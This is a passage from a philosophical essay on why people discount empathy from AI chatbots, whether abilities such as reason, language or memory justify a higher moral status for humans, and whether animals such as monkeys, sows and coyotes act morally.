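Rubin and colleagues also found that some participants suspected AI had helped the supposed human write the reply, though nobody had suggested it. The more they suspected this, the less empathic and supportive they found the reply. The suspicion may have lowered the ratings, or a reply that seemed cold may have aroused the suspicion. In Zhao's smaller study, the connection was not statistically significant.

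### Doubting the feeling, the commitment or the source

People may be unmoved by a chatbot's sympathy because they think it feels nothing, because they think it won't do anything for them later, or just because they dislike hearing from a machine. That dislike can't explain much of the result, because it should lower the value of every reply, and the replies that offered understanding lost almost no value.

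Doubt about feeling fits this pattern well. A machine that feels nothing can still describe a person's grief accurately, but if it writes that it shares the grief, the message is false. The doubt applies less obviously to a person who uses AI to polish a condolence letter, since the sender may be sad and just bad at writing. Yet if Rubin and colleagues' participants are typical, the recipient may value the letter less after learning that AI helped write it.

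Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, offers an explanation that covers this case. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that people value empathy partly for what it tells them about the future. When a friend takes the trouble to find the right words, we learn that she is close to us and will probably help again. We learn much less from empathy that is effortless, automated or delegated to someone else. *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) adds that empathy is a signal people believe because it takes effort to send. In experiments that varied how much effort storytellers and responders seemed to make, perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support.

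The orca Tahlequah, who carried her dead calf for 17 days, sent a costly signal in this sense, whatever she felt, while a chatbot can write a thousand condolences with little effort. This difference might help explain why observers so readily believed that she was grieving. But she showed no commitment to the observers, so her effort could only have been evidence of what she felt about her calf.

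The experiments on written replies are an awkward test of the commitment explanation for a similar reason. Participants in the first study believed that their reply came from another participant, but they had no reason to expect to meet that person again. If people value empathy because it signals future help, they should have expected hardly more help from a stranger than from a machine. Perry could plausibly answer that people respond to a stranger's sympathy out of habits formed among friends, but this would make the theory harder to test in this setting.

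A better test would give two groups of participants the same supportive message from an AI system but describe the system differently. One group would be told that it has feelings but will be deleted the next day, and the other that it has no feelings but is certain to keep checking on the user for years. If people discount AI empathy because they doubt the feeling, the first group should value the message more. If they doubt the commitment, the second group should value it more, and people should also be less dismissive of companion chatbots that remember them than of a program they use once.

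Whether people doubt a chatbot's feelings or its commitment matters for moral concern. A caring animal may move people partly because its care implies feeling, and this reason is the one most easily undermined when the carer is a machine. If people doubt that a chatbot feels anything, its kindness will give them little reason to think it can be hurt. Doubting its commitment doesn't have this effect. A traveller who comforts a stranger on a train and never sees him again has made no commitment, but she can still be hurt, and nobody would conclude from her leaving that it is fine to mistreat her.

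*Do you feel like (A)I feel?* objects to Perry's earlier view that empathy is worth less once people know AI produced it. The paper argues that a parent's empathy is valuable to a child even if the child doesn't recognise it as genuine. It also compares the dismissal of AI empathy with people's tendency to deny mental capacities to animals. Research has found that this tendency falls short of people's own standards, so common opinion about other minds can be biased. But the parent in the example does feel for the child, while it is disputed whether an AI system feels for anyone. That people have wrongly denied minds to animals is a reason to examine the evidence about AI, but it doesn't settle what that evidence will show.

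### What people rate and what they choose

People's ratings of AI empathy don't reliably predict what they will choose. In the first study in Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht's *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026), 152 people imagined twenty painful situations, such as arriving to tell their father how much they loved him and finding that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they picked from a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and read a sympathetic reply from that source. Student research assistants had written the human replies, and ChatGPT had written the AI ones.

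Across four studies, participants chose humans more often. But when they chose AI, they rated its replies as better, felt more heard and thought more effort had gone into the replies. The third study replaced the students' replies with ones selected for quality, some of them by trained crisis responders, and the fourth used participants' own experiences. The comparison isn't perfectly fair to humans, because participants tended to read AI replies when they were open to them. Still, effort alone doesn't seem to explain the preference for humans, since participants preferred to hear from a person even though they saw more effort in the AI replies.

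Other results also suggest that people can benefit from sympathy they would not choose. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment that compared accurately labeled AI and human replies, in which participants felt equally heard by both. AI seems to write well enough to make up for the value its replies lose when people know their source. Rubin and colleagues measured only that loss, because they gave everyone AI replies. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, many participants in that study chose to wait for a human when they could have had an AI reply at once. Some waited just to have a person read what they had written, without getting any reply, which better AI writing can't provide.

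Waiting for a human shows whose care people want to receive, but not how much they care about the AI. The evidence on that consists almost entirely of stated opinions. The participants who agreed that it is wrong to damage AIs without their consent gave up nothing by saying so, and neither did the survey respondents who favoured treating a sentient AI like a pet. Both groups may also never have expected to meet the machines they were asked about. People can rate AI's sympathy highly and still avoid it, so they could also endorse respect for AI and still insult a chatbot that gets an answer wrong.

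A behavioural test would have to ask people to give something up for the AI itself. For example, researchers could let participants spend part of their payment to spare Corion its overtime, and tell them that no human would benefit or find out. Even if participants did so, it would not necessarily show that they thought Corion could feel. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that mistreating AI could lead people to treat other people and animals worse, and someone with that worry has a reason to be kind to Corion while believing that it feels nothing. Kant disapproved of shooting the old dog on much the same grounds, without thinking that the dog was wronged.

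## Can uniquely human abilities justify a higher moral status?

Whether people would give up money to spare Corion its overtime is a question about people. Whether they should is a moral question, and many philosophers have approached such questions by naming an ability that only humans have. Their argument has this form:

1. Humans alone have ability X.
2. Ability X gives whoever has it a higher moral status.
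3. So humans have a higher moral status than any other being.

The argument that a uniquely human ability gives humans a higher moral status assumes that only humans have the ability and that having it confers higher status. Evidence about animals and machines can refute the first assumption but not the second. The argument also applies to all humans only if all humans have the ability. Only humans play the violin, for example, but most humans don't, so playing the violin couldn't justify a higher status for all of them.

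These philosophers usually want to defend moral-status humanism, the view that all humans have equal moral status, higher than that of any other animal. Figdor points out in *The Psychological Speciesism of Humanism* that a humanist in this sense can still campaign for animal welfare and even animal rights. But when human and animal interests conflict, as when researchers use animals to find a cure for a human disease, or when a wild animal wanders into a new housing development, the humanist puts the humans first and holds that morality justifies doing so.

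### Kant's version and Kagan's

In Kant's version of the argument, the uniquely human ability is rational autonomy, the ability to govern oneself by principles one has reason to accept. Kant held that a being with this ability is an end in itself and has a dignity that has no price, while other beings have value only as means. This dignity has no degrees, so all rational beings have it equally. Kant's premise about moral status doesn't mention species, so a rational Martian would have the same dignity as a human. His conclusion about humans therefore depends on two factual assumptions, that every human is autonomous and that no other creature on Earth is.

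Kagan's *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* argues for a modern version in which the features that give a being moral standing come in degrees, and a being with more of them should count for more unless something prevents it. People therefore count for more than dogs, and dogs for more than fish, because they have more of these features. Kagan contrasts this with what he calls unitarianism, the view that similar interests count equally whoever has them. If a woman and a rabbit have equally bad toothaches and there is only one painkiller, a unitarian would say the two pains matter equally, while Kagan would say the woman's may matter more. He still calls people's treatment of animals "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions".

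Kagan's argument does not depend on any capacity being unique to humans. The discovery that crows plan ahead would be a problem for a philosopher who thought only humans plan, but Kagan could assign crows a higher moral status. He also accepts that beings with much greater capacities than ours would have a higher status than we do.

But if moral status depends on degrees of mental capacity, some ordinary adults would seem to count for slightly more than others, since their capacities differ. Kagan replies that moral rules have to suit the people who follow them, and people can't reliably sort one another, or animals, into dozens of ranks. The best rules would probably recognise about half a dozen levels, with all ordinary adults on the same one, and would normally assign animals by species. As an illustration, he places great apes, whales and squid just below people, then dogs, pigs and parrots,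 then rabbits and cows, then other birds, fish and reptiles, and finally insects. Such a scheme would be rough, since it would rank Betty the toolmaking crow below a cow. However, Kagan says he knows too little about animals to draw the real divisions, and he would make exceptions for individuals with clearly unusual minds.

Critics can deny that having more of a feature gives a being higher moral status. People mature at different rates, but everyone above the voting age has one vote. Moral status might likewise depend on passing a threshold, which could be low enough for a mouse to pass. *All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?* (2020) instead objects to Kagan's choice of feature, denying that moral standing ultimately rests on agency. If it rests on the capacity to feel, a rabbit's limited ability to plan is no reason to give less weight to its toothache.

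### Tools, language, memory and mirrors

Scientists stopped treating toolmaking as the mark of humanity after Goodall watched a chimpanzee fish for termites. Toolmaking also turned out not to require a large brain. According to Scientific American, an unknown human relative shaped stones into cutting tools about 3.3 million years ago, long before brains in the human line began to expand. People who still see a difference in kind reply that an ape or a crow may learn which shapes work without understanding why. But humans don't always understand why either. Figdor cites a 2005 study by Silva, Page and Silva on chimpanzees' understanding of everyday physics, in which human adults did as poorly as animals on the same tasks.

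The claim that only humans have language has held up better. Some monkeys and birds have calls that refer to things around them, and some animals recombine their calls. But humans can put clauses inside other clauses without any fixed limit, as in "the keeper who fed the ape that stole the key". Linguists call this hierarchical syntax, and nobody has clearly found it in the natural communication of another species. This difference is narrower than the one people used to claim, that animals have no language at all, and it is less obvious why the ability to put clauses inside clauses should make anyone matter more.

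In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving introduced the term episodic memory for remembering particular events in one's life, as opposed to facts. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson reported an experiment in which scrub-jays hid peanuts and worms, which they prefer when fresh. Jays that had learned that worms rot searched for the worms after four hours but for the peanuts after five days, so they seemed to remember what they had hidden, where, and how long ago. By 2005 Tulving held that episodic memory also requires consciously reliving the event as part of one's own past, and that only humans do this. Many researchers now call the jays' memory "episodic-like", which leaves open whether the birds relive anything.

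In 1970 Gordon Gallup tested whether chimpanzees recognise themselves by marking their faces where they could see the marks only in a mirror. The chimpanzees used the mirror to touch the marks. Scientific American reports that Eurasian magpies can recognise themselves too, but Soler and colleagues found no evidence of this when they repeated the magpie experiment in 2020. An animal might pass the test without thinking of itself as someone with a past and a future. It could notice that the reflection moves exactly as its own body does, and use the reflection to find the mark. Failing the test is also weak evidence that an animal lacks self-awareness, especially if it knows others mainly by smell.

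In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that the biological continuity between humans and animals hides a deep discontinuity between their minds, which Darwin thought differed only in degree. In their view, humans are far better at reasoning about relations between relations. For example, an animal may learn to pick out two matching pictures, but it is harder to see that a pair of identical apples is like a pair of identical shoes, because the pairs share only the relation of sameness.

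Other researchers disagreed about where this ability comes from. Gentner and Christie (2008) think it is central to human intelligence, but argue that it and language strengthen each other as they develop. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, finds the case for a difference convincing and asks whether external symbol systems produce that difference. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggests that animals might reason better about relations if they had the experiences that prepare children to do so. If these suggestions are right, humans partly owe X to what they learn from one another. A child who grew up without language might then lack much of it, but humanists would not want that child to have a lower status.

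The uniqueness premise is still easy to defend when humans are compared only with other animals, if X is a narrow enough ability, such as proving theorems. But AI systems also prove theorems, and by 2026 they converse in many languages and handle nested clauses with ease. Figdor's statement of humanism excludes these systems by comparing humans only with other living things, and this restriction needs a reason. If the reason is that machines feel nothing, then higher status requires the ability to feel as well as X, and many animals can feel.

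### Seeing too much and seeing too little

In the early 1900s a German horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered that Hans was responding to slight movements his questioners unknowingly made when he reached the right number. Reading human thoughts into an animal is called anthropomorphism, and scientists long regarded it as a serious error. Unintended cues can also distort research that favours humans. In another commentary on Penn and colleagues, Gardner complained that virtually all the comparisons of children with chimpanzees they cite allowed the tester to cue the subject.

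The primatologist Frans de Waal thought that scientists who feared anthropomorphism often made the opposite mistake of refusing in advance to see traits that humans and animals share. He called this anthropodenial. A researcher may be making this mistake if they watch two chimpanzees embrace after a fight but write only "post-conflict contact" because "reconciliation" sounds too human. De Waal argued from evolution that when closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest assumption is that similar mental processes are responsible.

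The argument from shared descent is strong for chimpanzees and weaker for crows, whose last common ancestor with humans lived more than 300 million years ago. It doesn't support claims about chatbots, which resemble us because they learn from human writing, not because they share our ancestry. An orca's mourning and a chatbot's condolences may look equally human, but the resemblance is better evidence of feeling in the orca, though this doesn't show that the chatbot feels nothing.

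Definitions can also exclude animals in advance. Figdor observes that if colour vision meant human colour vision, no other species could have it. Whether jays have episodic memory is an empirical question only if the definition doesn't require memory exactly like ours. Clayton and Russell proposed that if jays relive past events, they do so in a way that fits a jay's experience, not a human's. Tulving's claim that only humans relive the past could then turn out to be true, but not by definition.

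### Humans who lack the ability

Even if some abilities are unique to humans, the overlap argument, often called the argument from marginal cases, holds that any ability all animals lack is also lacking in some humans. Ladwig (2023), in *Do Animals Have Rights?*, describes it as a simple "moral set theory". Some humans never acquire the abilities that set humans apart, such as using language and reasoning about right and wrong. Many animals share the abilities that nearly all humans do have, such as feeling pain.

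McMahan's *Radical Cognitive Limitation* considers real people whose mental capacities and potential are no greater than a chimpanzee's, in some cases because the genes that directed their brain growth were different from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* notes that such people have much stronger protection from harmful research than other primates do, even when they are no better able to understand the research or consent to it. Almost everyone thinks they should have this protection. Someone who bases moral status on a uniquely human ability must therefore either extend the protection to animals whose abilities are similar to these people's or find another reason for giving it to these people.

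A third option is to protect these humans less, which is why many people find the whole discussion offensive. The Philosophical Salon's *How do we define what is human and what is not?* objects that philosophers who base moral standing on individual capacities imply that people with severe cognitive disabilities have a weaker claim to moral attention, even if these philosophers only wanted better treatment for animals.

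Being unable to speak is a misfortune for a person but not for a dog, because only humans normally speak. Elizabeth Anderson, whose argument Figdor discusses, compares a toddler who cannot fully learn a language with a parrot or chimpanzee of the same linguistic ability. The toddler is worse off, because a human life requires language and a parrot's doesn't. That is a good reason to help the child learn to communicate, but it isn't obviously a reason to give her a higher moral status.

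Kagan imagines a golden retriever that takes a supervitamin and becomes a person, able to write poetry and discuss its plans for the summer. If status depended on what is normal for a species, the retriever would still have the status of a dog, which hardly anyone would accept. A defender of this view could say that the norm for a species can raise an individual's status but never lower it, and would then have to explain why it works in only one direction.

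Babies can't reason, but most of them will, and this potential might justify giving them a higher moral status. It can't do so for the people McMahan describes, because they never had it. Kagan (2016), in *What's wrong with speciesism?*, considers a looser idea he calls modal personism, on which it matters that someone could have been a person, even if they can never become one now. By a person, he means a being with capacities like those of an ordinary adult. He thinks most people are modal personists and not speciesists, though he isn't confident the view is defensible.

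One difficulty is deciding what "could have been" includes. We can easily say that a man who suffered brain damage at birth could have been a person in this sense. A woman whose genes ruled out higher reasoning from conception would have needed different genes, and if we may imagine changes that large, perhaps a chimpanzee could have been a person too. Kagan uses the idea only to reduce the gap, giving severely impaired humans a higher status than animals with similar minds but probably a lower one than other people. He adds that rules suited to our limitations might put all except the most severely impaired on the ordinary human level, since we are poor at judging such cases and may be unable to bring ourselves to treat these people differently. This would protect most disabled people, but their families may want a reason that doesn't depend on other people's limitations.

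**Relationships.** Every human is somebody's child, and a severely disabled person can have a place in a family and a community. These relationships create duties mainly for the people in them. A father, for example, has special duties to his daughter that strangers don't have. If status depended on relationships, an unloved orphan would have a lower status and a much-loved dog would have a higher one. Relationships can also support claims on behalf of animals. Ladwig argues that because people have made many animals dependent on them, they owe those animals more than protection and emergency help, and should represent them politically.

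The philosopher Kieran Setiya argues in *Humanism* (2019) that being human is itself ethically relevant, whatever a person's abilities. He thinks we have a reason to care about humans that doesn't apply to other animals, and that humans hold rights against us that no other animal holds. A person with the most severe congenital disability is as human as anyone else, so on this view the overlap argument gives no reason to doubt her equal worth.

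One objection is that "she is human" is no better a reason than "she is white". Setiya responds with a non-biological concept of the human being, so nobody's status depends on their genome. Bernard Williams, who defended a similar view, noted that racists seldom appeal to skin colour alone. They add claims about intelligence or character, which suggests that even they don't think colour is a sufficient reason. But people will run into a burning building on hearing that there is a human being inside, without asking for further reasons. This is an accurate description of how people think, but a reason can seem sufficient without being so, and people have often thought it enough that someone belonged to their own tribe.

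Figdor also doubts that this concept would include everyone Setiya wants to protect. Societies have classed disabled people, deformed infants and non-white people as animals or demons, often because they considered these people mentally inferior. Setiya believes that humanism offers the most compelling objections to racism and sexism. Figdor answers that humanism resembles them, because it too separates "us" from "them" and ranks the minds of "them" lower. History supports her warning, but racism differs from humanism because racists held false beliefs about their victims' minds and wrongly denied that these people were human. A humanist can condemn both errors.

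A humanist who accepts Setiya's view has to give up the argument from uniqueness, because if being human is enough for higher moral status, it makes no difference whether chimpanzees have language. The view also concerns what *we* have reason to do, so it may be a better argument for loyalty among humans than for a ranking that everyone should accept. An intelligent alien choosing between a human and a chimpanzee might have no reason to prefer the human. Many people who favoured humans in Caviola et al.'s experiments also seem to have been expressing loyalty.

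### Whether ranking minds can rank lives

Figdor's main objection would apply even if every human had X. It relies on a distinction that Stephen Darwall drew between two kinds of respect. Appraisal respect is admiration for merit, and people deserve it in different amounts. Recognition respect is what we owe all persons equally, whatever their merits. A genius deserves more admiration than other people but has no stronger claim not to be killed. We also admire eagles for their eyesight, which is much better than ours, without concluding that their lives matter more. Figdor treats higher moral status as greater recognition respect, and her argument goes roughly as follows:

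1. Human mental capacities evolved, just as the eagle's eyesight did.
2. Evolution has no highest point. A family tree of species tells us which are related, not which are better.
3. We can rank species on a particular scale, such as sharpness of vision, and a high rank may deserve admiration.
4. The ranking doesn't tell us whether the capacity confers moral status, so someone who thinks it does has to add that claim.
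5. Humanists add it for capacities in which humans rank highest. If they do so because they think human lives matter more, they have assumed what they set out to prove.

Figdor calls this circular reasoning psychological speciesism, to distinguish it from biological speciesism, which favours humans for their genes. People could once justify the fourth step by appealing to the *scala naturae*, or ladder of nature, which ranked living things by both their nature and their worth, with humans above all other animals. A higher mind therefore automatically meant a worthier life. Darwin's theory removed this justification, and in Figdor's view humanists have not replaced it.

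Her main example is episodic memory. Suppose that scrub-jays pass every agreed test for it but remember only episodes of hiding food, while humans remember weddings, quarrels and journeys. The psychologist David Premack suggested that the two differ in this way, and scientists could test his suggestion by counting the kinds of situation in which each species remembers events. If humans remembered events in more kinds of situation, that would be an impressive fact about human memory. To conclude that human lives matter more, we would also have to assume that a more versatile memory gives its owner a higher status. On that assumption, the patient known as HM, who could form no new memories of events after brain surgery for epilepsy, would seem to rank below a jay. Tulving said that his claim about human memory was not "a campaign for human superiority".

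Figdor's argument works against anyone who infers that a life is more valuable simply because its capacities are more sophisticated. But it doesn't establish her conclusion that no evolved capacity can justify valuing one kind of life above another. If it did, we seemingly couldn't give a dog more moral weight than a nematode on the grounds that the dog can suffer, since the capacity to suffer also evolved. Facts about nerves don't prove by themselves that suffering matters morally, but we can support that claim without assuming anything about the moral status of dogs, because suffering is bad for whoever experiences it.

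Humanists can best answer Figdor by giving the same kind of support for rational autonomy. People can wrong an autonomous being in ways they can't wrong a jay. They can break promises to it or run its life against its considered wishes, and if they kill it, they destroy projects it chose and worked on for years. These reasons don't depend on the being's species or on the premise that human lives matter more, and they would apply equally to an ape or a Martian that turned out to be autonomous.

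Figdor considers Mark Rowlands's related argument that people lose more by dying because they have invested effort in their futures. She replies that a greater loss justifies only greater appraisal respect, unless we already assume that the life has greater moral value. This reply is hard to accept, because if a woman loses something she has worked towards for years, that is bad for her no matter how much anyone admires her.

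However, the humanist answer may not establish a higher status. Ladwig points out that only beings with language can benefit directly from freedom of speech, and only those who understand what an office is can use a vote. People therefore have rights that would be useless to a dog. But severe pain is bad in itself, whether the victim is a brilliant intellectual or a one-year-old child. When torturers humiliate a prisoner as well as hurting him, they wrong him in two ways, but the humiliation doesn't make his pain matter more than equal pain in a dog. On this view, autonomy gives a being additional rights without giving more weight to the interests it shares with others. Ladwig starts from the needs that ordinary adults have as vulnerable animals, so he doesn't need comparisons with disabled people to reach this conclusion.

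Kagan would need a further argument to show that equal pain can count for less in a dog. Moral-status humanists would need that argument and another that covers humans who aren't autonomous. So the best defence of autonomy doesn't justify giving all humans a higher status, though it explains why killing or controlling most humans wrongs them in special ways.

### When the ability turns out to be shared

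If a philosopher bases humans' higher moral status on a capacity she thinks only humans have, and then learns that another being has it, she can extend the status to that being, redefine the capacity so that the being lacks it, or stop relying on uniqueness.

Anyone who really believes that a capacity confers higher moral status should, to be consistent, extend that status to anything else that has the capacity. Kagan would extend it to a snake that proved to have the mind of a cat. Someone who believed that language alone confers higher status would now have to grant it to chatbots, which few people are willing to do. Their reluctance may be justified, but it suggests that they never thought language was enough. When only humans could talk, nobody had to decide whether language mattered in itself or only as a sign of thoughts and feelings. If it is only a sign, a chatbot's fluency is questionable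 evidence that it thinks or feels, and other signs that an animal can suffer still count even though it cannot talk.

Redefining a capacity is legitimate when the old definition missed what people had good reason to value. Scientific American says that the Venus flytrap remembers being touched, because its trap closes after two touches and it produces digestive enzymes after five. If that counts as memory, memory in this broad sense was never what people thought important about human lives. Someone who valued memory because it lets people look back on their lives can narrow the definition to that ability without being unfair to the flytrap.

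Changing the definition of an ability only because an unwelcome candidate has met it is special pleading. This can be hard to distinguish from a reasonable revision, but some questions help. Could the person have given the reason for the new definition before learning who would meet it? Does the reason explain why the ability matters morally? Would they apply the definition to humans who fail to meet it, and accept an animal or machine that meets it? Tulving's revised account of episodic memory is reasonable by these standards, because he offered it as a testable claim in psychology and drew no moral conclusion from it. A humanist who used it to rank lives would also have to explain why reliving the past confers status and what that implies about the amnesic patient HM.

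Figdor argues that humanists are guilty of special pleading when they count an ability if humans do better than animals but not if animals do better. She cites an experiment by Inoue and Matsuzawa in which chimpanzees remembered numerals better than human adults did. Nobody concluded that chimpanzees have a higher moral status, which was sensible. By the same reasoning, if humans had done better on the test, that would not have shown that they have a higher moral status.

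The complaint Monin heard after each advance in AI, that the machine was only mimicking, deserves the same scrutiny. A mathematician may reasonably say that a proof shows intelligence only if whoever wrote it understood it. But she should then be able to say what would count as understanding in a machine, and accept that the proof shows intelligence if a machine meets that standard. People can also loosen a definition unfairly. An activist who calls every alarm call a language to give monkeys the status of speakers is basing that status on the word "language", not on anything monkeys need.

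Basing moral status on something other than uniqueness avoids these disputes over definitions. Ladwig asks which human interests deserve protection and then looks for other beings that share them. Figdor suggests starting with forms of treatment, such as killing, experimentation or directly causing suffering, and asking what could justify treating some beings differently from others. The answer might vary with the treatment, so a being could have strong protection from pain but weaker protection from being killed. New findings about animals would still matter under either approach. If crows make plans, for example, caging them may frustrate those plans, which would be a reason not to cage them even if every other bird planned too.

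## Do moral behaviour and agency raise moral status?

Compassion and a sense of fairness might give animals moral claims, as a crow's ability to plan might. Many philosophers have thought that morality is what sets humans apart, and some have based rights on it. H. J. McCloskey argued that a being without even the potential for moral capacity cannot have moral rights. Tibor Machan held that humans are more important than anything else in nature because a normal human life involves moral tasks. If some animals act morally, these arguments should favour them too, unless moral capacity is a bad reason to favour anyone, including humans.

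Mark Rowlands argues that some animals can act from moral motives, and he calls these animals moral subjects. According to *Animal Morality*, these motives include sympathy, compassion, kindness, patience and a sense of fairness. He doesn't call the animals moral agents, because he thinks they probably lack the concepts, and the ability to reflect on their own thoughts, that responsibility requires. A dog that comforts a crying child out of sympathy would be a moral subject, but it would make no sense to blame the dog for ignoring the next child.

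Rowlands sets three conditions for being a moral subject. The animal must be sensitive to what makes a situation good or bad, such as another's distress. It must be possible to judge that sensitivity as right or wrong, and it must come from a reliable mechanism in the animal, not from chance. A dog that is distressed by a child's distress doesn't need the thought that suffering is bad, because in being distressed it already treats the suffering as bad. Rowlands also counts malice and spite as moral emotions, so an ape that torments a rival out of spite would be a moral subject too.

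### Monkeys that went hungry

In 1964 Stanley Wechkin, Jules Masserman and William Terris, at Northwestern University, gave rhesus monkeys a device that delivered food but also gave another monkey a painful electric shock. Simoneau-Gilbert (2025) recounts in *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?* that most of the monkeys stopped taking the food, and that two of them refused to eat, one for five days and the other for twelve.

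On the moral reading, the monkeys went hungry because they were concerned about the one receiving the shocks. On the non-moral reading, they found the sight and sound of a monkey in pain unpleasant and avoided it as they would have avoided a siren, and they may also have feared being shocked next. The researchers titled one paper "Shock to a Conspecific as an Aversive Stimulus", which suits the non-moral reading, and another "'Altruistic' Behaviour in Rhesus Monkeys", which suits the moral one, although the quotation marks around "Altruistic" suggest caution.

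Many psychologists would prefer the non-moral reading because of Morgan's Canon, the rule that scientists shouldn't explain behaviour by a higher mental process when a lower one will do. Critics complain that nobody has said clearly which processes are higher. It would be more useful to run an experiment in which the monkey can close a screen that shuts out the other monkey's cries but doesn't stop the shocks. A monkey that only wanted relief from the cries would close the screen and eat, while one concerned about the other monkey would still go without food.

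On Simoneau-Gilbert's own theory, the two readings differ less. She argues that an animal can grasp the badness of another's suffering just by catching the feeling, even if it has no wish to help, provided its distress is about the other animal and resembles what that animal feels. On this view, the monkey differs from someone annoyed by a siren if its distress is about the other monkey. But a monkey could grasp that the shocks are bad for its companion and still stop them only to relieve its own distress, so the theory doesn't show that the monkeys acted from compassion.

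### A sow who cannot reach the piglet

In *Animal Morality*, Susana Monsó, Judith Benz-Schwarzburg and Annika Bremhorst leave such disputes aside, suppose that some animals are moral subjects, and ask what people would then owe them. Their main example is an imaginary sow called Sustitia, who comes in several versions. In the first, she can feel pleasure and pain but takes no interest in other pigs. She lives in a stall too small to walk around in, on a slatted floor that injures her legs. The stall harms her because it makes her suffer.

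The second Sustitia lives in the same stall but also has sympathy. Whenever she notices another pig in distress, she feels distress about it and an urge to comfort the pig. One day she watches a piglet squeal as someone docks his tail, and the stall keeps her from going to him. Monsó and colleagues argue that her distress harms her, and that people also harm her by preventing her from caring for the piglet.

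To explain the second harm, they use the capabilities approach, which the philosopher Martha Nussbaum extended to animals. On this approach, an animal lives well if it can do and be the things that are both valuable and central to the life of its kind. People can harm an animal by preventing this, even if it feels no pain. The rival view is that only pleasure and pain make an animal's life better or worse. Few philosophers now accept that view for humans, but it is common in discussions of how farmers should keep pigs and hens.

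The two views disagree most clearly when an animal stops suffering. Suppose Sustitia hears so many squeals that she no longer reacts to them. If only pleasure and pain count, she is now better off. Monsó and colleagues think the farm has harmed her again by making a caring animal callous. They take the same view of a third Sustitia, whom scientists have genetically altered as an embryo so that she can never feel distress, because she can never sympathise with another pig either. People began to debate deliberately producing farm animals that can't suffer after blind chickens, bred by accident, seemed less distressed by crowding.

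Nussbaum adds that some animal pain, such as grief for a dead child or parent, may be valuable because it is part of a good attachment. If that is right, a drug that ended the orca Tahlequah's grief on the first day would have spared her pain but also taken away something valuable in her life.

Someone who counts only pleasure and pain can explain part of this. A sow who has stopped responding to other pigs has probably also lost the pleasure of their company, which that view counts as a harm. To separate the two views, we would have to imagine a callous sow whose life contains as much pleasure as before. Many people would still feel that she had lost something, but others wouldn't, and Monsó and colleagues accept that their case ultimately rests on intuitions like these. They also assume Nussbaum's approach without defending it.

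Even if the approach is right, it doesn't make morality special. A stall that stops a sow from building a nest for her piglets also keeps her from something central to her life, and nest-building need not be moral. Showing compassion would be one more thing that people should let her do. Monsó and colleagues claim no more than that, and say the sympathetic sow's situation is different from the first sow's but not necessarily worse. Nussbaum likewise thinks complex animals can suffer more kinds of harm, but does not think this gives their species greater worth. Morality therefore adds to the interests that people should protect, but does not raise the animal's moral status. Ladwig similarly thinks a person's autonomy adds rights without making her pain count for more.

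The extra interests could still change how people judge ordinary practices. Dairy cows prefer companions they have known for a long time, but farmers regroup them by milk yield and pregnancy. Rescuing a dog from the street may separate it from every dog it knows. The psychologist Harry Harlow raised rhesus monkeys without mothers, and these monkeys later ignored, abused or killed their own babies. More recently, researchers hoping to develop an animal model of callousness damaged a part of rats' brains involved in emotion, which made the rats less helpful to one another. If only pain matters, the objection to this research depends on how much the rats suffered. On Monsó and colleagues' view, the lost ability to care is a further objection. But they admit that scientists can't yet say confidently that any of these animals have moral capacities, so people may be doing these harms without knowing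 it.

### Whether kindness should earn protection

One objection to the stronger claim that compassionate animals have a higher moral status than indifferent ones is that the capacity to suffer is already enough for moral status. Reptiles can feel pain, for example, but Simoneau-Gilbert notes that researchers have not found empathy in them. If compassion raised an animal's status, a lizard's burn would matter less than a rat's because the lizard does not comfort others. Participants in the *Cruel nature* surveys showed a similar bias when they gave less moral standing to animals that seemed harmful, and ranking animals by compassion would turn that bias into a principle. People do not accept this principle in medicine, where a dentist would wrong unkind patients by giving anaesthetic only to kind ones.

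Animals that are moral subjects in Rowlands's sense are not responsible for their behaviour, so they deserve neither punishment for spite nor reward for compassion. A vicious animal therefore differs from a criminal who loses some rights, because the criminal is responsible for the crime.

The philosopher Christiane Bailey has pointed out that if animals are treated simply as moral patients, they can have rights without having duties or sophisticated minds. Making rights depend on morality would also give up that advantage. Evidence that animals act morally still shows that someone like Machan, who claims that humans matter more because only they are moral, is wrong about the facts. But anyone who uses it to win rights for apes and dogs has accepted his standard, which lizards would still fail.

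### Agency by degrees

Rowlands separates moral subjects sharply from moral agents. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard also draws a sharp line, reserving moral agency for beings that can step back from their motives and ask whether those motives are good reasons to act. Simoneau-Gilbert objects that children pose a problem for such views, because anyone who defends a sharp line has to say roughly at what age a child becomes a moral agent. She finds it more plausible that moral agency comes in degrees and combines several abilities, some for understanding what is good or wrong and others for self-control. Some animals would then be moral agents, though to a much lesser degree than most humans.

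She bases her case for animals on empathy. An animal that becomes distressed when another is can grasp that suffering is bad. If it can also tell when one animal hurts another on purpose, it can grasp why that is wrong. Animals that form relationships come to expect certain treatment from each other, and become angry when they don't get it. Coyotes, for instance, avoid biting their playmates hard so that the game will continue. Empathy helps an animal notice a companion's anger and adjust its behaviour.

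Simoneau-Gilbert considers the objection that an animal may be angry only because it predicted wrongly. A coyote that expects a gentle nip and gets a hard bite could be angry without any sense that its playmate *ought* to have been gentle, just as a person may kick a door that unexpectedly sticks. Anger is therefore weak evidence of a moral expectation unless the animal also distinguishes deliberate bites from accidental ones.

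Part of the dispute about thresholds is over definitions. The primatologist Frans de Waal complained that Korsgaard's view was like reserving the word "tower" for the top of the building. Simon Fitzpatrick replied that Korsgaard can accept that human morality grew out of animal instincts and still use "moral agency" only for reflective self-control. Under either definition, people would still have to decide how to treat a coyote that understands a little.

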